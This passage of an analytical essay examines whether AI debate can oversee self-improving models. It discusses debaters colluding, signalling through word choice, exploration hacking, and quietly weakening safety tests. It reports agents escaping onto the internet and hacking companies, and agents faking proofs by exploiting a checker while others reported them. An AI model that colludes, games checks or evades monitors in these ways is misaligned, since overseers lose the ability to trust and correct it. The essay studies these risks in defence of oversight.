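Still, debaters with the same weights can make different choices because they have different roles and instructions. In Google DeepMind's training experiment, the critic rarely conceded anything to a generator with the same weights. A model that counted both roles' rewards as its own would have no reason to compete, since the two rewards always add up to 1. But this kind of training normally reinforces whatever did well in each role, which favors competition even if the model counts both rewards as its own.

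### The argument that capable AIs would collude

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, think the debaters would stop opposing each other once they became capable enough to matter. *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of lethal problems, says that schemes for playing AIs off against each other stop working when the AIs can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, and that a group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably act as one. Probable guesses about the code may be enough, and the AIs don't need to share goals. If Alice and Bob want different things, they could agree to build a successor that pursues both in proportion. People could not join such an agreement, because they can't tell from an AI's code whether it would keep the agreement.

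Yudkowsky and Soares make a less technical case on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answering the question *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* They compare this to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, and the children have a chest of treasure from which they reward anyone who informs on a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the arrangement to last only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

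In debate, the chest corresponds to the reward. The zero-sum argument assumes that the developer controls which debater gets it, but two systems able to take over the training process could ignore the judge's verdict. The analogy therefore applies to later generations of debaters that are capable of this, and has little bearing on weaker ones. A developer would have to know when its systems had reached that point.

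Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the temptation would be greatest when oversight was about to succeed. If people were close to building a superintelligence that reliably did what they wanted, any misaligned AI helping them would be about to lose its last chance at power. The value of *v* in the table above would then be at its highest. A debate about whether to promote a safer successor could be such a moment, so good behaviour in a thousand routine debates would be weak evidence of how the debaters would behave in that one.

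Yudkowsky and Soares also ask whether the AIs doing the monitoring would be smart enough to understand every trick, yet "dumb enough" not to betray people themselves. This objection applies to debate because Bob must be about as capable as Alice. A much weaker Bob might be easier to trust, but he would miss more faults.

The debaters might also communicate in secret. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, models can already send each other hidden messages, even when trained separately. In a debate, Alice could use an odd choice of words in the transcript to signal that she wants a truce, and the judge would read it as ordinary prose.

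The worry became more concrete in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet and later hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes this as a series of secret AI "civilizations", in which swarms of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and obtain resources, pressured one another, and chose leaders. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 472* (2026) that the agents' spontaneous communication was among the things that worried him most, because it could make it easier for AI systems to develop misaligned goals.

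These events are good evidence that current agents can organise themselves without being told to. They are weaker evidence that debaters would cooperate, because agents that cheat together on a task all benefit, while a debater loses its reward when its opponent cheats undetected.

### Yudkowsky and Irving in August 2026

Yudkowsky and Irving discussed their disagreements for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, an alignment conference, in August 2026. They began by taking turns stating beliefs the other might reject, with the listener raising a hand higher to show stronger disagreement. According to *Transcript: Yudkowsky & Irving debate scalable oversight* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky first claimed that superalignment, the alignment of systems far more capable than people, is "beyond the reach of current human institutions". Irving raised his hand high. They then discussed how Irving's new research organisation,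 Resolution, hopes to make a difference, before discussing scalable oversight in depth.

Irving disagrees strongly even though he isn't confident in existing methods. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he says that none of the methods people are applying is certain to work at scale, and that obfuscated arguments still have no good solution. He says current models can keep up an adversarial exchange for only a couple of turns before their accuracy decays, while people can debate for hours and cover hundreds of points. Experiments on today's models therefore leave out much of what superintelligent debaters would do. He thinks the companies' mix of character training, scalable oversight and monitoring could work, but he knows of no strong argument that it will. He also says that AI development should slow down now.

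Yudkowsky and Soares could accept most of this. They object that schemes that use AIs to watch other AIs become so complicated that nobody can see where they fail. The two sides disagree about whether researchers can find those failures in time. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people will have to get it right on the first try, and they doubt that more AIs will help a developer that can't get good work out of one.

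Irving thinks researchers can learn some of what they need in advance. Resolution plans to write mathematical models of a superintelligent system and work out whether an oversight method would succeed in them. It also plans small experiments, each designed to reproduce one obstacle that Irving expects later. Obfuscated arguments are the best example supporting his view, because researchers found them in debates between people years before AI systems could argue that well.

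Collusion may be harder to study in small experiments than obfuscated arguments are. Any debater with limited ability can run into an obfuscated argument, but a debater will collude only if it has something to gain and can recognise the opportunity. Researchers could therefore find no collusion in a small experiment simply because the models were too weak. They can give weak models a shared goal, but that shows what happens once the goal exists, not whether training would produce it.

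Irving himself distrusts the assumption that good behaviour carries over to new situations. He recalls DeepMind's Sparrow model, which had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. A developer could likewise train debaters to criticise each other's mathematical arguments fiercely, then find that they are more lenient when debating a change to their own successor. Sparrow was much weaker than today's models, and Irving accepts that generalisation may improve as models do, but he doesn't think developers should count on it.

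### Would training break up a conspiracy?

A supporter of debate can answer that training works against collusion in every round, because a copy wins when it exposes the other, and training makes that behaviour more common. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the reward even overrode an instruction to give wrong answers.

Suppose the debaters have learned to protect each other, but one of them still reveals a fault in one debate out of 10,000. In a training run of 50,000 debates, this would happen about five times, and the chance that it never happens is under 1%. Each time, the debater that revealed the fault earns a reward. If it happens only once in a million debates, there is a 95% chance that it never happens in the run, and training has nothing to reinforce. Whether training ends the collusion therefore depends on whether the debaters try enough different strategies. It also depends on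 the judge recognising the fault as real, because a debater that reveals a real fault and loses will learn not to reveal faults.

More seriously, the debaters could compete honestly in training and cooperate only on decisions that matter to them. If a developer runs 50,000 training debates and then uses the same debaters for five decisions about a successor, the training rewards don't directly shape how they behave in those five. The reply holds only if the debaters can't tell the two situations apart, or if their habit of exposing each other is strong enough to carry over. The developer could make training debates look like real decisions, but this would be hard if the debaters know how the developer works, especially if they helped write the training code.

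Debaters could follow such a plan without remembering earlier debates, because a rule such as "keep quiet about faults of this kind" can be stored in their weights. People who deal with each other repeatedly often cooperate because they can punish a betrayal later. A debater that starts each debate afresh can't do that, but it can still follow the stored rule. Irving makes a related point in reply to Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who has argued that models trained on tasks lasting a week or a month won't learn to take over the world, because that would take longer. Irving says a plan lasting several years can consist of tasks that each take less than a week, and a model that can do those tasks may be able to carry out the whole plan.

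Agents that do AI research can also leave messages in places such as code comments, shared notes and the documentation of earlier experiments. A developer could keep debaters from writing to anything that their opponents or successors will read. That would be easy for the debates themselves but much harder for the research being debated.

Another reply is to use debaters from different developers. Bob would then know less about how Alice thinks, and the two would be less likely to have picked up the same goal in training. This requires their training to have been separate, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and some learn from each other's outputs. The debaters must also be about equally capable, and the outside model needs access to logs and code that companies normally hide from competitors. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that even separately trained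 models can exchange secret messages and strike deals, using different developers would make collusion harder but not rule it out.

It's unclear from history whether rivals with different goals would unite against a weaker party. European colonial powers fought each other for centuries, and local peoples often allied with one against another, but these alliances seldom left the local peoples better off. Opposing lawyers share a profession and a jargon, and they may meet each other far more often than they meet any one client, yet most still argue for their own side. But a court can punish lawyers who betray their clients, and the lawyers can't overthrow the court. Debate would resemble a court only as long as the developer could detect collusion and could still shut the debaters down.

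### Agents that reported one another

A simulated mathematics conference at Google DeepMind produced some direct evidence on whether copies of a model will expose each other. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues describe it in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026). They gave 100 agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in a formal language that a program could check. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had the same weights and core instructions but randomly assigned personas, each with its own area of mathematics. The researchers introduced the agents to one another as peers at a scientific conference who were supposed to work together.

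The DeepMind agents were told not to cheat, but one found a hole in the proof checker that let it redefine the symbols in a theorem so that the statement became trivial, and then prove the trivial version. The trick spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes every problem still open had a fake proof. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that about a quarter of the agents audited the proofs, boycotted the work or filed complaints.

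An agent called prover-beta told the others that the proofs were fake and explained how the trick worked. "That's why you can't understand their math—there is no math!" it wrote. It filed bug reports demanding that the cheaters be disqualified, and noted in its research journal that it would stop proving theorems until integrity was restored. The agents could send complaints through a private channel that supposedly went to the conference organisers, but Paglieri and colleagues read the messages only after the run, so the cheating went on.

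The experiment is evidence against the idea that copies of a model will automatically protect each other. Some agents exposed others with identical weights, without being rewarded for it and before any person had noticed the problem. Their objections were specific enough for a person to check. In a debate, prover-beta's message would have gone to a judge, who could have looked at one of the redefined symbols and ruled the proof invalid. Clark notes that the agents trying to stop the cheating lacked the tools to do so. Debate would give them a way to stop it, by letting them appeal to a judge with the power to reject proofs.

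But most of the agents didn't object. If no agent both cheated and objected, about 60 of the 100 did neither. A debate has only one opponent, and if Bob had been picked at random from the 100, he would have objected about one time in four. A reward for exposing faults should raise that share, but the conference offered no such reward, so it couldn't show this.

The case also comes from a single run, and the cheaters had little to offer the others in return for silence. The agents had no known goal beyond the conference that the fake proofs would have advanced, so *v* was probably close to zero. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about systems for which *v* is very high. To test their argument, researchers would have to give the agents who might complain a strong reason of their own to let the cheating continue.

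## What would a developer have to show before relying on debate?

A developer can't rule out collusion by inspecting its debaters, because it can't read their goals. It has to argue from how it trained the debaters, how it uses them and how much harm they could do. UK AISI made such an argument in its 2025 sketch of a safety case based on debate.

The sketch describes an AI agent, slightly more capable than people, that does research inside an AI company. Developers send it a question that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The agent works for a fixed time, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. A second copy of the model discusses ideas with staff but can't run code. This copy needs a separate argument. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by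 faking results.

Before relying on this agent, the developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has made the debaters good at debate.
2. Debaters that are good at debate answer honestly most of the time.
3. The agent stays honest in use.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

UK AISI defines honesty as giving correct answers, so an innocent mistake counts the same as a lie. AISI did not think anyone could make a strong case with 2025 techniques. A company whose models build their successors has a harder task because it must defend the claims again for each generation.

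### Exploration guarantees

Being good at debate means playing close to equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by switching strategies. A developer can see when training stops improving the results, but this may happen because the debaters are stuck on a mediocre strategy or are deliberately avoiding a better one.

Researchers call deliberate avoidance "exploration hacking". As with collusion, training can't teach Bob to expose a kind of fault he never mentions. An exploration guarantee is evidence that the debaters are not passing up much reward in this way. It would show that training had ended any collusion to stay silent about faults, at least in the training debates.

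UK AISI considers this easier than looking for scheming directly, because scheming is hard to define and reward is a number, but it doesn't know how to get such a guarantee. One idea is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If Bob soon wins much more often, Alice was not playing her best strategy. Another is to have a weaker model that the developer trusts write many arguments, and keep the best one. The improvement gives a minimum for what the stronger model should be able to achieve through training. Researchers could also build models that deliberately hold back, then test which training methods stop them from doing so. UK AISI strongly expects the solution to require new techniques for examining a model's internals.

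Recursive self-improvement weakens most of these ideas. Training Bob against a frozen Alice proves little if Bob is holding back too, which is likely when both are copies of one model. A trusted older model falls further behind with each generation, so the minimum it sets becomes less informative. UK AISI also assumes that the debaters can't manipulate their own training by exploiting knowledge of how it changes their weights. That assumption is reasonable for a system slightly more capable than people, but it will stop being reasonable at some later generation, and nobody knows which. A model that helped write the training code might also have a simpler way to manipulate its training.

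Exploration also helps only if the judge rewards the right things. In Google DeepMind's early runs, the critic explored well enough to learn to win with long critiques, and the generator's accuracy collapsed.

### From good play to correct answers

For the second claim, UK AISI compares the debaters' answers with those of an imaginary procedure, *M*, because a developer that needs a debate doesn't know the true answers. *M* works through every possible argument and counterargument and gets a ruling on each branch. In the training-recipe example, *M* would check all 1,048,576 final steps, then do the same for every other way Alice could have split her claim. The developer has to show that *M* would nearly always be right, and that a debate following a single path reaches almost the same answers.

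Debate and *M* might disagree mainly because of obfuscated arguments, where *M* would find the hidden flaw but the debaters might not. UK AISI relies on prover-estimator debate to close this gap when arguments are stable. When they aren't, it expects the protocol to return no answer, which is safe but not useful. Safety then depends on how the developer responds, and a company in a hurry might take the lack of an answer to mean that there is no objection and promote the change anyway.

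*M* could also be wrong. If people judge only the final steps, no single judge sees that Alice has used "unchanged behaviour" in two different senses. Cross-examination penalises this trick, but prover-estimator debate doesn't. UK AISI hopes researchers can combine the two.

In the sketch, the judge during training is a model that imitates people. The developer has to show that people don't make too many systematic errors on these questions, and that the model imitates them accurately. The imitator might also misrepresent human judgment to help the debaters. UK AISI thinks the developer can guard against this by using a model too weak to scheme, since imitating a person doesn't take superhuman ability. This part of the argument holds up better than most under recursive self-improvement, because the developer can keep using an old imitator as the debaters improve. But an old imitator will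 have to predict how people would judge research methods that didn't exist when it was trained.

The error rate also has to be very low. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the model trained by debate still got about 25% of new mathematics problems wrong, even at its best. Most of those errors were probably failures of ability rather than deception, but they all count under UK AISI's definition. An agent that takes thousands of actions would need a far lower error rate on much less clear-cut questions.

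### Training that continues in use

A model might debate honestly during training and behave differently once deployed. UK AISI proposes to keep training the model throughout deployment. The developer would use debate to assess every answer and action of the agent, and would regularly update the model on the results. The model's reward would therefore depend on winning debates for as long as it is in use.

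The developer also trains a copy of the model to check finished papers. The copy debates each paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every debate. Repeating the debate doesn't help if the same persuasive error fools the judge every time.

Recursive self-improvement keeps replacing the model that continued training corrects. Each successor starts work with an error rate that nobody has measured in practice, and corrections to the old model may not carry over. Training also needs examples of mistakes, and a model that does 10,000 routine tasks well and sabotages only its successor provides just one, possibly after the damage is done. UK AISI accepts that its third and fourth claims do not hold when a few errors can do great harm.

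### When one error is enough

Whether a setting can tolerate errors depends on how many it takes to cause a disaster. To be cautious, UK AISI treats every error as the most harmful action available to the agent. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being such an error. The chance of successful sabotage is about one in nine million if it takes ten errors, but 63% if it takes only one.

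Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic. An agent could make no errors in nine runs and ten in the tenth, and its average error rate would still be 0.1%. UK AISI resets the data centre after each run so that the agent can't build on earlier sabotage, but acknowledges that copies of one model might coordinate without exchanging messages. Continued training could also make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to do the same damage.

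Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original debate proposal, calls a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. This means that the most damage one bad decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, must be small compared with everything at stake. For example, if a bad experiment wastes at most $1,000 of computing and the developer retrains after every 200 decisions, it can lose at most $200,000 before correcting the model.

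Over *T* decisions, UK AISI gives a limit on the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, that is proportional to

ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*

Here ε′ is the share of answers that remain wrong after training. The first term is the cost of learning from mistakes, which shrinks per decision as *T* grows, while the second term does not. With ρ at $1,000 and ε′ at 0.1%, the second term comes to about $1 per decision, leaving aside the constant of proportionality, which a company can easily afford. But if a flawed successor could cause people to lose control of AI, ρ is as large as everything at stake, and retraining after every decision wouldn't help.

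The developer keeps the old model, so it can reverse the promotion of a flawed successor if someone notices the fault in time. This gets harder once the successor has written code, produced training data and graded other models. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 recommend that developers be able to trace all such uses of a misaligned model and remove their effects, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). Records good enough to do this would keep a promotion reversible for longer. They wouldn't help if the successor had copied itself elsewhere, or if it had hidden the fault well enough that nobody looked for it.

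UK AISI's early ideas for high-stakes settings include having the agent propose many possible actions and debate them before it takes any, so that the developer catches errors in advance. UK AISI expects this to help but not to be enough. It also suggests that the errors people miss may tend to be minor. This seems plausible for ordinary mistakes, but a dishonest debater would look for serious errors that people miss.

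### Which decisions a developer can undo

The safety case therefore fits some decisions in recursive self-improvement much better than others.

| Decision | What a mistake does | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Routine experiment | Wastes computing or produces a false result | Usually, by repeating the experiment |
| Change to training | Affects every model trained with the new recipe | Yes, until later work depends on those models |
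| Change to evaluations | Hides faults in other changes | Partly, if the developer kept the old tests |
| Promotion of a successor | Lets a flawed model help build the next one | Perhaps, if someone notices early |

A harmful change to an evaluation can look harmless. Suppose an agent speeds up a safety test by dropping the longest 5% of its cases. This looks like ordinary engineering, and the average score hardly changes. But if the successor misbehaves mainly on long tasks, the test will no longer detect it. Bob will then lack that evidence in every later debate about the successor, however hard he tries to win. Running the old and new tests side by side for one generation would be an easy precaution.

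### Two thousand changes a day

Suppose a company's agents propose 2,000 changes a day. At 15 minutes per debate, judging all of them takes 500 hours a day, or full-time work for about 63 people. Even if these judges matched the 88% accuracy of the best lay judges in experiments, they would wrongly reject about 240 sound changes a day.

Debating a random 2% of the changes takes only 10 hours and is a reasonable way to monitor routine work. If judges find no faults in 400 debates over ten days, and would have recognised any that came up, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.75% of all changes are faulty, which could still mean almost 15 faulty changes a day.

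A sample is far less useful against a rare and serious fault. If one of the day's 2,000 changes would corrupt the successor's training, it has a 98% chance of not being debated. Sampling is even worse at catching harm spread over several changes. If five changes are harmless alone but dangerous together, the sample has about a 0.4% chance of including at least two of them, and the judges would see those two in separate debates. UK AISI raises the same problem with an agent's individual actions, and says that catching errors that are harmful only in combination may require methods other than debate.

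A developer could instead spend its judges' time where mistakes are hardest to undo. Suppose ten of the 2,000 changes affect training or evaluations. Debating each for four hours would take 40 hours, and debating a 2% sample of the rest would take another 10. Seven full-time judges could do this. But a dishonest agent would then try to pass off a change to training as routine, which would cut the change's chance of being debated from 100% to 2%.

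*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026), published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposes a way to make this harder. People would sort an AI system's expected actions into risk tiers before a research project begins. The system could then act only through a single gateway, ordinary software that permits only operations people have approved in advance. This would stop the system from proposing one action and carrying out another, but people could still put an action in the wrong tier because they misunderstood what it would do.

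The workload could also grow quickly. Ginns and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the work its agents do per researcher, measured in workdays, rose elevenfold in five months of 2026. If the number of changes rose as fast, judging all of them would take 5,500 hours a day, and even the 2% sample would take 110 hours.

### Where current proposals put a person

Ginns and colleagues let routine work run at full speed. Anything harder to reverse, including a change to the training process or the evaluations, requires a written case and human approval. Creating or promoting a successor always requires both. One monitoring model from the same company checks every action, and a second from a different provider has to approve everything that isn't routine. The second monitor reports to an external panel. Any monitor can freeze a run, but only a person on that panel can restart it.

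Ginns and colleagues tested the plan on paper against five imagined incidents, each modelled on something AI systems had done in experiments. The plan would have stopped three of them before they took effect. It also depends on companies giving a competitor's model access to their most sensitive research, which Ginns and colleagues acknowledge may require a law.

In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes slowing the loop by waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Sixty days contain about 43 working days, which would give ten judges roughly 3,400 hours. At two hours per debate, they could judge the 293 repeated debates from the earlier example almost six times over. The developer would also have time to repeat experiments that the debaters disagree about. But the extra time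 doesn't help much if the judges can't follow the arguments.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before the model moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that training takes place offline and that the company can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. For recursive self-improvement, the move from research to internal deployment matters most, because that is when a successor can start helping staff build the next model. It may do so for months before a public release.

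OpenAI also wants developers to document their safety arguments before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Several senior managers, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. According to IT之家, the run should pause automatically if nobody responds to an urgent safety alert in time.

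A veto suits decisions where approving a bad change is much worse than rejecting a good one. Suppose each of three reviewers independently misses 30% of serious faults and wrongly objects to 10% of sound runs. If any one objection stops a run, the group misses 2.7% of faults but blocks 27% of sound runs. With a majority vote, it misses 22% and blocks 3%. However, reviewers who read the same document will often miss the same faults, so the real advantage of a veto is smaller.

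| Proposal | When people decide | What can stop or delay the process |
|---|---|---|
| Ginns and colleagues | Before changes that are hard to reverse, and before every successor | A freeze by any monitor, which only the external panel can lift |
| Amodei | Before a much stronger model helps build the next | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days |
| OpenAI | Before a frontier training run continues, and between stages of deployment | A veto by any senior reviewer, or an automatic pause |

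The human checks in these plans rely on written cases, monitoring and waiting periods, not on debates. OpenAI's summary of its framework lists model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as its main measures. Google DeepMind has trained models by debate, but in a research experiment on mathematics, not to decide whether to promote a successor. A company might hold debates in an internal review without mentioning them in a summary. But a developer can't cite any of these plans as evidence that debate works for decisions about promoting a successor.

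Debate could fit into all three. If the AI system that proposes a change also writes the case for it, the human reviewer hears only one side, much like a judge in consultancy. In the plan by Ginns and colleagues, the second monitor could act as Bob and argue against the written case. The gateway's tamper-evident record would give the judge evidence that neither debater could fake. Outside experts could serve as judges, since they have less to gain from a fast promotion. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company has already begun letting assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate its models and safeguards from the inside.

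### Christiano's view of the odds

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that the numbers were subjective. In a podcast interview in November, speaking for himself, he described the risk over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He said it would be significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed.

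Christiano also doesn't expect existing methods to be enough. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, according to the interviewer's summary in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). The summary doesn't mention debate, which he helped to invent, so it shows only that he doesn't make an exception for it. He does expect better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, and training by debate is one attempt to build a better grader.

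A developer could combine debate with other methods, as UK AISI recommends. These could include tests that tempt a model to misbehave, or evidence from the model's internal workings. The gain depends on the methods not sharing a weakness.

Christiano also sees a risk in waiting periods, because he thinks there is a good chance that a very powerful model would be stolen or leak while a company held it back for safety. Patel reports that Christiano wants companies to pause further progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Without that protection, someone else could run the model even if judges had rejected it after 60 to 90 days of careful debates.

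Patel summarizes the remaining hope as AI systems working out how to align superintelligence while they improve themselves. UK AISI had similar work in mind for its offline agent. Carefully contained early systems might do essential alignment research in a low-stakes setting, where debate could oversee each experiment and the developer could repeat any that looked doubtful. The stakes rise when the developer uses the results to train and promote a successor, because a mistake that the debates missed could affect every later generation.
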